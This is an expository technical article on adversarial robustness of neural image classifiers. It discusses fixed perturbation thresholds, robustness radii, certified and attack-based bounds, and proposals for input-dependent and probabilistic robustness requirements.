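# Input-dependent robustness radii for neural classifiers: non-uniform and probabilistic alternatives to a fixed perturbation threshold

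## What does a fixed perturbation threshold measure?

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns one label from a finite list. In image recognition, the numbers are pixel values, the labels are words such as "cat" or "truck", and $f$ is usually a neural network that scores each label and returns the one with the highest score. A network can be accurate on ordinary photographs, yet someone who knows the network can often make it mislabel one with a change too slight for a person to notice. This change is called a perturbation, written $\delta$, and an altered input $x+\delta$ that gets the wrong label is an adversarial example. A classifier is robust to the extent that small perturbations do not change its correct labels. Most research defines "small" by a single threshold $\epsilon$ and tests every input at that size.

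### Norms

To speak of the size of a perturbation one needs a norm, a rule that turns a vector of changes into a single length. Two norms account for most of the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation is its straight-line length. A threshold on this norm limits the perturbation's overall size, but an attacker can spread the change across many coordinates or concentrate it in one. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a threshold on it lets an attacker change every coordinate at once, each by up to the threshold.

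On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the customary $\ell_\infty$ threshold is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255 that researchers divide by 255. The threshold therefore lets each of the image's 3,072 values go up or down by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. The customary $\ell_2$ threshold on the same images is 0.5, which allows quite different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ threshold, but changing a single value by half its range stays within that threshold.

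### Threshold, radius and robust accuracy

A classifier is locally robust at $x$, for the threshold $\epsilon$, if $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$. The permitted points form a ball around $x$ (under $\ell_\infty$ the "ball" is a cube), and the answer is yes or no. The robustness radius carries more information. It is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently:

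$$r(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\}.$$

Local robustness at $\epsilon$ then just means $r(x)>\epsilon$.

For a linear classifier the radius has a closed form, which Hein and Andriushchenko, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, obtained as a special case of a more general bound. Let the score of label $j$ be $\langle w_j,x\rangle$, and let $c$ be the label with the highest score. A perturbation of $\ell_p$ size $\|\delta\|_p$ can cut the lead of $c$ over $j$ by at most $\|w_c-w_j\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The nearest change of label therefore lies at

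$$r(x)=\min_{j\neq c}\frac{\langle w_c-w_j,\,x\rangle}{\|w_c-w_j\|_q}.$$

For a linear classifier with two labels, a score lead of 1 and a weight difference of $(3,4)$, the $\ell_2$ radius is $1/5=0.2$ and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is $1/7\approx 0.14$. The radius grows with the lead and shrinks as the scores become more sensitive to the input. There is no such formula for calculating the radius of a deep network.

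Radii vary a good deal even within one network. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, estimated $\ell_\infty$ radii for an 18-layer image network and found a median of 0.00089 for inputs it classified correctly and 0.00017 for those it misclassified. Adversarial training (training on perturbed images) raised the medians to 0.0033 and 0.00049. The individual values are somewhat uncertain because they come from a fast approximation, but the median for correctly classified inputs was at least five times the median for misclassified ones, both before and after adversarial training.

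Robust accuracy compresses all these distances into one share, the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point within the threshold. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$A(\epsilon)=\frac1n\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } r(x_i)>\epsilon\,\}.$$

An input with the wrong label counts as a failure at any threshold, however stable that wrong label may be.

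Suppose five correctly classified inputs have radii 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0. Three of the radii exceed 0.4, so robust accuracy at that threshold is 60%. Only one exceeds 1.0, so robust accuracy there is 20%. Plotting robust accuracy against the threshold gives a step curve that starts at 100% and drops by 20 percentage points at each radius, reaching zero at 2.0. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting such curves instead of values at single thresholds. The area under the curve is the mean radius, here 0.76, because each input contributes a strip of height one fifth and length $r(x_i)$.

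Suppose a second classifier has radii 0.39, 0.39, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.41 on the same inputs. Its robust accuracy at 0.4 is also 60%, but its mean radius is 0.40 and none of its inputs is robust at 0.5. A third classifier, with radii 0.01, 0.01, 5, 5 and 5, also has 60% robust accuracy at 0.4, although a tiny perturbation can change the label of two inputs and only a large one can change the label of the other three. Robust accuracy at 0.4 depends only on which side of 0.4 each radius falls.

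### Attacks bound the radius from above, proofs from below

Exact radii are rarely available. Computing exact robust accuracy for $\ell_p$ balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), so in practice researchers bound the radius from above or below.

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the label. If it succeeds at distance 0.6, the input's robustness radius is at most 0.6. A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, since a better search might have succeeded. Attacks therefore give only upper bounds on the radius, and robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A proof that no perturbation below some size changes the label gives a lower bound on the radius, called the input's certified radius. If the proof fails to reach 0.4, the input may still be robust at 0.4.

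The table extends the five-input example with invented values for both kinds of bound.

| Input | Certified radius | Robustness radius | Distance at which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier still labels four of the five inputs correctly under attack, which suggests a robust accuracy of 80%. The true robust accuracy is 60%, and the proofs certify 40%. Researchers who work with proofs usually publish the certified accuracy curve, which shows, for each $r$, the share of inputs that are correctly classified with a certified radius of at least $r$. Apart from ties at exactly $r$, the true curve is never below the certified curve or above the curve from attacks.

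The upper bound from an attack and the lower bound from a guarantee can be far apart. Hein and Andriushchenko, who gave what they describe as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs, tested a kernel classifier (an older type of model than a deep network) on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Without regularization, their attack needed an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 2.39, while the average guarantee was 0.037. The true average lies between these values, which differ by a factor of 65, and they attribute much of the gap to a loose bound. The bounds can also meet. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used formal verification to construct adversarial examples and prove that no closer ones exist. This let them confirm that one defence, retraining on adversarial examples, had increased the necessary distortion by a factor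 of 4.2. Exact answers take a lot of computation, which is one reason most published figures for robust accuracy come from attacks.

### Where the fixed threshold came from

In the earliest attack on deep networks, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would alter a given image's label, so each image had its own distance instead of a fixed threshold (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*). The search was slow, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same fixed amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the network's loss (its training error). This method needs only one step, but it requires choosing $\epsilon$ beforehand. *Towards Evaluating the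 Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was designed to be fast, not to find minimal perturbations.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes too small for the image format to store. Digital images often use 8 bits per value, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Their well-known example on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used a perturbation of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after the network's own rescaling. On MNIST they went up to 0.25 because the digits are almost pure black and white, and people read them easily under changes of that order. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images they used 0.1. Where they justified the size, they based it on the dataset or the file format rather than the particular image.

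Fixed thresholds became standard practice with adversarial training in its modern form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed training as a contest between a network with parameters $\theta$ and an adversary who may add any perturbation from a set $S$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

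Here $L$ is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. They took $S$ to be the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with the same radius for every image in each dataset. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest attack. They also plotted accuracy at other perturbation sizes, but later work adopted 8/255.

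Benchmarks then standardised the threshold. RobustBench, the public leaderboard set up by Croce and colleagues, ranks defences at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences of 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results for only one threshold. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues still describe evaluation at one predefined size as the common practice, which they set out to replace.

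Sources differ on whether anyone ever justified these values. Risse and colleagues trace the CIFAR-10 thresholds to the 8-bit colour channels and report that they know of no stated reasons for the choice. Croce and colleagues write that researchers chose thresholds so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. Both can be right, because requiring the true label to stay the same only sets an upper limit on the threshold. It rules out very large values but gives no reason to prefer 8/255 to 6/255. Because the same threshold applies to every image, the image closest to a change in true class determines the upper limit.

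### Why researchers keep it

Fixing the norm and the threshold gives every defence the same threat model, a precise statement of what the adversary may do, so defences from different groups can be compared by one number each. The same ball can be used in training and testing, so that the test matches the adversary the defence was meant to resist. Croce and colleagues list the lack of such a match among the reported shortcomings of an earlier benchmark, along with perturbations that were far too large. Testing at one size also takes less computation than measuring a distance. AutoAttack, the standard suite behind RobustBench, runs four attacks in sequence and applies each one only to the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

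Independence from the classifier under test seems a stronger argument for a common threshold than convenience. If the designers of a defence could choose a separate perturbation size for each image, they could choose small sizes where the defence is weak, and the score would mean very little. Any input-dependent alternative needs a rule that prevents this. However, Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small $\ell_p$ perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and the ranking of defences can change with the threshold.

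### Three different changes to the definition

The standard robustness requirement at a correctly classified input $x$ is that $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$. Proposals relax or reshape this requirement in three places, and they are easy to confuse because "non-uniform robustness" could describe any of them.

One alternative replaces the fixed threshold $\epsilon$ with a required size $s(x)$ that varies by input. The region is still a ball, and the classifier must still withstand every perturbation inside it. Changing the required size is different from observing that measured radii vary. The curve in the five-input example uses five different measured radii, but each point on it holds all five inputs to the same required size.

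*Size by direction.* A method can replace the ball with a region that extends further in some directions than in others, such as the ellipsoid $\sum_i(\delta_i/a_i)^2\le 1$, where $a_i$ is the largest change allowed along coordinate $i$ alone. For example, it might allow large changes to the background of a picture and small changes to the object. The same ellipsoid can apply to every input, so this change does not imply the previous one, but a method can combine the two.

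One alternative keeps the ball but requires the label to hold for most perturbations instead of every perturbation. It draws $\delta$ at random from the ball and requires that the label change with probability at most some tolerance $\rho$. This removes the adversary, which makes a large difference in high dimensions. Suppose a linear score has 3,072 weights of equal magnitude $m$, and each input changes by $\pm\epsilon$. An adversary who picks the sign of each change can shift the score by $3072\,m\epsilon$, whereas random signs mostly cancel and typically shift it by about $\sqrt{3072}\,m\epsilon$, some 55 times less. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same gap in training on MNIST. A network trained with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 17.9% for the same kind of network after adversarial training.

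Randomized smoothing replaces a network's answer with its most frequent answer under random noise. This noise is part of how the smoothed classifier computes its label, and the guarantee that Anderson and colleagues restate holds for every perturbation within the certified $\ell_2$ radius, not just for most of them. Varying the noise level from input to input changes the classifier and its certified radii, but the standard each input has to meet can stay the same.

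## When does a single threshold misdescribe robustness?

A single threshold can misdescribe robustness for several unrelated reasons, and only some of them call for a threshold that varies by input.

### Perturbations that change the true label

A test at a fixed threshold assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the ball. If a perturbation inside the ball turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still outputs "3" passes the test but misclassifies the altered image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such an image an invariance adversarial example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier's output changes even though the correct label does not.

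Let $\mathcal O(x)$ be the label that people give to $x$, with $\bot$ for images that nobody can label. For an image with true label $y$, the distance to the nearest label-changing perturbation is

$$h(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

Unlike the robustness radius, $h(x)$ does not depend on the classifier. If the threshold exceeds $h(x)$, no classifier can both be correct at every point of the ball and count as robust at $x$.

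To find such cases on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 test digits and searched the training images of other classes for the closest match to each, allowing small shifts and rotations. They used each match to build a perturbation within the threshold. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in a pixel editor that enforced the threshold. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with an equal number of untouched digits. The team counted a label as changed when at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

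| $\ell_\infty$ threshold | Maker of the perturbation | Share of digits with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 | person | 26% |
| 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 | person | 88% |

All the evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 untouched digits, so careless labelling does not explain these figures. Mądry and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.3 for MNIST, so for at least a fifth of the digits in this sample, the standard ball contains images of another class. Every share in the table is a lower bound, because a more skilful search might have changed more labels.

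A single threshold can make a published robustness score very misleading. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a threshold of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm perturbed by that amount, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct that the network's answer stays the same throughout those balls, but for many of the digits the answer should change.

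Training for robustness made the problem worse. An undefended network gave the new label to 33% of the digits that people relabelled at 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 gave it to none. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this mistake because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits and lacks the in-between shapes that would expose it. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, the adversarially trained networks agreed with people more often, but still less often than an undefended network.

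A smaller threshold avoids these errors but reduces protection elsewhere, because $\ell_p$ distance tracks human perception poorly. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size 19, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Any threshold large enough to cover the noise also requires the classifier to label the pineapple image as a goldfinch. A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. Under a perfect distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a nearest-neighbour rule would classify everything correctly.

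It is less clear whether 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. It failed on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked version of each of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 1,902 were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a recognisable object of another class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

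The 727 invalid images make up 28% of the network's failures and 7% of the test set. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Most of its failures at 8/255 are therefore real, and the threshold is roughly right for most images but too large for a minority. The exact share is uncertain because it relies on three raters from the team that built the network, a limitation Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. They also estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, but this assumes, without checking, that the raters would correctly classify every image the network did. The estimate is close to the plateau of about 90% that they extrapolate for ever larger networks and training sets.

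Their count of invalid images could also be too low, because the raters saw only images on which the attack had changed the network's label. If an attack had turned an image into something else but the network had kept its old label, the image would have counted as a success for the network and the raters would never have seen it. The MNIST study looked for this case. The share of invalid images probably depends on the network too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations from attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily. If so, this flaw in the benchmark matters more as defences improve. It also matters more at larger thresholds. Some groups have trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand 32/255, although Tramèr and colleagues point out that perturbations of that size can blend one class into another.

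### Rankings that reverse

Even when every label in the ball is correct, the choice of threshold can determine which classifier ranks as more robust. Risse and colleagues attacked small CIFAR-10 networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from the errors they report.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
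| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training is the best at a perturbation size of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Both sizes are common in published comparisons. A stronger attack might change the sizes at which the methods switch rank, but the 19-point gap between adversarial training and the provable bound at 8/255 is hard to attribute to a weak attack.

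In principle, which of two classifiers is more robust can change any number of times as the threshold grows. Risse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of thresholds, and any choice of winner at each, some dataset and some pair of perfectly accurate classifiers produce exactly those winners. Their construction puts the data on a line, with one class to the left of a wide gap and the other to the right. One classifier's boundary is at the left edge of the gap and the other's is at the right edge. As the threshold grows, each classifier stops being robust at the points on its own side, nearest first, and the spacing of the points determines which classifier loses more at each threshold.

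Changing the norm can reverse a ranking too. For a linear classifier with two labels and weights $w$, a switch from $\ell_{p_1}$ to $\ell_{p_2}$ only stretches the curve of robust accuracy along the threshold axis:

$$A_{p_1}(\epsilon)=A_{p_2}(c\,\epsilon),\qquad c=\frac{\|w\|_{q_1}}{\|w\|_{q_2}},\qquad \frac1{p_i}+\frac1{q_i}=1 .$$

The factor $c$ depends on the weights, so the curves of two linear classifiers stretch by different amounts and may cross under $\ell_2$ but not under $\ell_\infty$. With non-linear classifiers, the shape of the curve can also change. Göpfert and Göpfert concluded that linear examples are not enough for studying robustness.

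A customary threshold also becomes a target for training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues found curves that bend close to the perturbation size used in training, as one would expect if training had pushed the decision boundary just past the threshold. They call this a possible sign of overfitting, but the curves alone cannot establish whether it is.

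A more extreme case occurs in fast adversarial training, which saves time by taking a single gradient step for each image. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network trained this way at 8/255 whose robustness had collapsed. Its accuracy stayed high under single steps of 6/255 but fell sharply under steps of only 2/255. The network had learned to withstand particular step lengths, a failure they call epsilon overfitting. They address this by varying the step size during training according to the curvature of the loss around the images. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, their method reached 45.56% accuracy under a ten-step attack, compared with 17.23% without the step-size calculation.

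This is a reason not to train at a single perturbation size, but it doesn't apply to testing. The ball of radius 8/255 contains all the smaller perturbations, so a multi-step attack that searches the whole ball finds the weak spots, and robust accuracy correctly drops to nearly zero. Teymourian and colleagues evaluate at 8/255 throughout their main comparisons. Their results do suggest that this threshold is harder to meet on some datasets than others. An older fast method came within about 3 percentage points of theirs on a subset of ImageNet but scored 1.9% on PathMNIST, where theirs scored 35.54%. They attribute the difficulty of the medical images partly to shorter distances between classes than in CIFAR-10, and also to finer textures and uneven class sizes.

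Reporting the whole curve deals with most of this without requiring a different threshold for each input. However, it takes more computation and doesn't show which perturbation sizes matter. If two curves cross, someone still has to decide whether 1/255 or 8/255 is the relevant size, and Risse and colleagues accept that some notion of scale remains necessary. If the attacker's limit is known, the ranking at that limit is the one to use, and crossings at other sizes are irrelevant.

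### One adversarial point or many

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the adversarial perturbations around every input. The defended model's robust accuracy is 0%, the same as with no defence, because an input counts as a failure if even one adversarial perturbation remains.

Their alternative, adversarial sparsity, measures how much freedom an attack needs to succeed. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, they draw a random direction and widen a cone around it until the cone contains a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ that changes the label. Sparsity is the cone's average angle over many directions. Under $\ell_\infty$, they start from a random corner of the cube, where each coordinate has moved by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and find the smallest $m$ for which the attack succeeds when it can reset the signs of $m$ randomly chosen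 coordinates. Sparsity is the average of $m$, so a high value means that adversarial points are rare.

A simplified case connects this to an actual count. Suppose that $k$ of the $2^n$ corners are adversarial and that they are scattered at random. Freeing $m$ coordinates puts $2^m$ corners within reach, and about $k\,2^m/2^n$ of those are adversarial. That number reaches one when

$$m\approx n-\log_2 k .$$

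CIFAR-10 images have $n=3072$ coordinates, and Olivier and Raj measured an average of 56.8 for an undefended 18-layer network. If the adversarial corners were scattered at random, fewer than one corner in $2^{55}$ would be adversarial, and random sampling would have practically no chance of finding one. Real adversarial points are surely more clustered than that, so the figure only roughly indicates how rare they can be around a network that every serious attack defeats.

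The table gives their $\ell_\infty$ results for the same architecture at 8/255. The three preprocessing defences were already years old, and stronger attacks had broken them.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56.8 |
| Feature squeezing | 0% | 60.1 |
| Spatial smoothing | 0% | 77.7 |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 80.9 |
| Training on patchworks of several images (RICAP) | 0% | 105 |
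| Adversarial training | 47% | 277 |

Robust accuracy does not distinguish between five of these rows. JPEG compression and spatial smoothing seem to remove some adversarial perturbations, but they also cut accuracy on clean images from 88% to 77% and 74% respectively. Under $\ell_2$, the patchwork training raised sparsity, but none of the three preprocessing defences did.

Sparsity can also mislead. Suppose that brightening one particular pixel always changed the label. Half of all corners would then be adversarial, and the attack would succeed at once when it started from one of them. From the other corners it would succeed only when it reached that pixel, on average after about 1,536 others. The overall average would be about 768, far above the value for adversarial training. Olivier and Raj raise a case of this kind and say that sparsity reflects the number of adversarial points only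 when those points do not favour some directions.

Comparisons of sparsity between strong defences also need care, because the average covers only inputs where the attack succeeds. A large network with 66% robust accuracy had a sparsity of 202, lower than the 277 of the small network in the table, which had 47% robust accuracy. The stronger network is presumably fully robust on the easier inputs, which removes them from its average and leaves the hard ones. Its lower sparsity therefore does not mean that it is weaker at any given input.

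An attacker who knows the network needs only one adversarial point and will usually find it. The yes-or-no test is the right one against such an attacker, and Olivier and Raj agree that accuracy should probably remain the primary measure for strong defences. The number of adversarial points matters when the perturbation comes from random noise or from an attacker who cannot choose it freely. The probabilistic definitions are meant for these cases.

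### The case for a common threshold

The usual thresholds seem small compared with the distances between classes. If two images with different labels are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, their $\epsilon$-balls intersect, and no classifier can assign both labels to a point in the intersection. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four image datasets for the pairs of images with different labels that were closest in $\ell_\infty$ distance.

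| Dataset | Closest pair in the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Twice the usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |

Every distance is more than twice the threshold, excluding a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. For MNIST, where the distance is 0.737, this holds even at a threshold of 0.3.

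Yang and colleagues use this separation to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose that any two classes lie at least $2r$ apart and that the classifier returns the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. An image perturbed by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than $r$ from every other, so its label does not change. They conclude that the loss of accuracy that usually comes with robust training is a shortcoming of current methods and is not inevitable. In their experiments, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%, and robust accuracy was about 50 points higher on the training images than on the test images. Later progress partly supports their conclusion. The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues classified 93.7% of clean images correctly, although the best undefended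 networks were by then close to 100%.

The proof requires separation between all possible images of two classes, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. The smallest distance can only shrink as the sample grows. Risse and colleagues found a minimum of 0.27 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the full training set gives 0.212. For 10,000 images of German traffic signs, they found 0.07. Half of that is 0.035, barely above 8/255 (about 0.031), and a larger sample could well reduce it to less than 8/255.

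The separation between classes seems to contradict the human studies. On MNIST, the closest images of different classes are 0.737 apart, yet people relabelled digits after changes of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the distance is nearly seven times the threshold, yet 727 attacked images no longer showed their original class. Both findings can be true because separation measures only the distance between existing images, and a 3 can become a readable 5 without matching any existing 5 pixel for pixel. Two real digits almost always differ by nearly the full range from black to white at some pixel, and under $\ell_\infty$ one such pixel is enough to make them far apart. Separation therefore shows that a classifier can reach perfect robust accuracy on the benchmark at the usual threshold, but not that its labels for the altered images would be correct. The classifier in the proof would still label many 3s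 as 3 after they had been changed into readable 5s.

Another argument for a common threshold is that an attacker who can change every pixel by 8 steps can do so on any picture, however hard it is to classify. Relaxing the requirement where the classifier performs badly would excuse its errors at exactly the inputs an attacker would pick. This seems decisive against any required size that depends on the classifier's performance. The argument is weaker when a perturbation within the attacker's budget changes the true label. If it turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that answers "5" is correct, because it should give the true label of the altered image. One could keep the budget and demand the true label at every point of the ball, but that would take human labels for the whole ball. Requiring a constant label only up to some size $s(x)\le h(x)$ is a workable substitute, provided that someone can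 say how large $h(x)$ is.

A common threshold also prevents designers from choosing required sizes that flatter their own classifier. The classifier with radii 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0 scores 60% at a threshold of 0.4. If its designers could set a required size for each input, they could choose 0.09, 0.29, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.99. The score would rise to 100%, yet the test would look stricter because the average required size would be 0.75. A milder form of this can arise unintentionally. Bartoldson and colleagues screened for invalid images only among those their own network had misclassified, so the screening could not lower the network's score.

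A required size that varies by input must therefore come from the images and human judgement, without reference to the classifier under test. The hand-edited digits of Tramèr and colleagues meet this condition because the evaluators' labels did not depend on any network. Producing them required a person to edit the pixels and a panel to evaluate the results. Even a successful edit gives only an upper bound on $h(x)$, because a smaller edit might also have changed the label.

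## How large should the robustness radius be at each input?

Suppose the data consist of three points on a line, a red one at 0 and blue ones at 1 and 20. A fixed threshold above 0.5 makes the balls around 0 and 1 intersect, so no classifier can be correct and robust at both. A threshold below 0.5 avoids the conflict, but it requires almost no robustness at 20, where the nearest red point is 20 away.

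One remedy is to give each point a radius of half the distance to the nearest point with the other label. The radii are then 0.5, 0.5 and 10. Balls around points with opposite labels cannot overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between the two points. The radii also depend only on the data, not on the classifier under test.

### Regions that cost no accuracy

The Bayes optimal classifier has the highest accuracy that the data distribution allows. With two labels, it returns the more probable one at each input. Accuracy determines its answers only where data occur, and perturbations often move an input to a point where none occur. In the line example, the classifier must return red at 0 and blue at 1 and 20, but its answer at 0.3 is arbitrary because no data point appears there.

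Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, fill the gaps as Yang and colleagues did in their separation proof, with the label of the nearest possible input. They call the result the neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier. In the line example its boundary is at 0.5. They then give each input $x$ a region in which the label should stay the same:

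$$V_x=\{z:\ \|z-x\|<\text{distance from } z \text{ to the nearest input with the other label}\}.$$

Here an input's label is the more probable one. The region $V_0$ is everything to the left of 0.5, $V_1$ is everything to the right of 0.5, and $V_{20}$ is everything to the right of 10.

Their Theorem 4 shows that requiring robustness on these regions does not reduce accuracy. Even if a prediction counts as correct only when the label is right throughout $V_x$, the neighborhood preserving classifier is as accurate as the Bayes optimal classifier is on unperturbed inputs. This holds because every point of $V_x$ is closer to $x$ than to any input with the other label, so its nearest possible input has the same label as $x$.

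Theorem 5 claims that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions at every input, but this is false for regions of arbitrary shape. The proof assumes that a region larger than $V_x$ must overlap the region of an input with the other label. That is true at 0 and 1, but $V_{20}$ could extend left from 10 to 0.5 without touching the red region. With red points at 0 and 10 and blue points at 4 and 6, all four regions can grow at once. The classifier returns blue between 2 and 8, while $V_4$ covers only 2 to 7 and $V_6$ only 3 to 8. Both can expand to the whole blue interval, and the regions of the two red points can each expand to the whole red area.

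When the robustness regions are balls, no accurate classifier can have a larger radius at every input than the neighborhood preserving classifier, at least if the number of possible inputs is finite. Let $m$ be the distance between the closest two inputs with opposite labels. An accurate classifier must change its label somewhere on the segment between them, so its radii at these two inputs add up to at most $m$. The neighborhood preserving classifier has radius $m/2$ at each, so no accurate classifier can have a larger radius at both. This optimality is modest, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call their classifier a local maximum that others can beat in some places.

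The half-distance ball is the largest ball centred at $x$ that fits inside $V_x$. Let $D(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input $x'$ with the other label. If $\|z-x\|<D(x)/2$, then by the triangle inequality $z$ is more than $D(x)/2$ from every input with the other label, so it belongs to $V_x$. The midpoint between $x$ and $x'$ is equally far from both, so it lies outside $V_x$ and no larger ball fits. $V_x$ can extend much further in other directions, as $V_{20}$ does to the right, and the ball then covers only part of it.

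### Why nearest neighbours need more votes

A $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a point by a majority vote among the $k$ closest training examples. As the number of examples $n$ grows, its accuracy approaches the best possible if $k$ grows without limit while $k/n$ shrinks to zero. Robustness is a stronger requirement because the vote must be correct at every point of a region.

Suppose that on some stretch of the line each training label is blue with probability 40%, so red is the right answer. A vote among 101 neighbours wrongly returns blue about 2% of the time, which hardly affects accuracy. But if the stretch holds 100 separate groups of 101 neighbours, the chance that at least one group votes wrongly is about 87%. An input is not robust if its region contains even one point where the vote is wrong. The chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially with the number of neighbours $k$,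 while the number of groups grows almost in proportion to the number of training points $n$, so $k$ has to grow faster than $\log n$.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, had already shown that with a constant $k$ the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever labels are random. They proved that $k$ of order $\sqrt{d\,n\log n}$ is enough, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, but left open whether it had to be so large. For a million examples with ten coordinates, that is nearly 12,000 neighbors, ignoring constants, whereas $\log n$ is about 14. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri mostly answered this question by showing that growth faster than $\log n$ suffices for robustness on slightly shrunken versions of $V_x$, and that growth at the rate of $\log n$ fails for some distributions.

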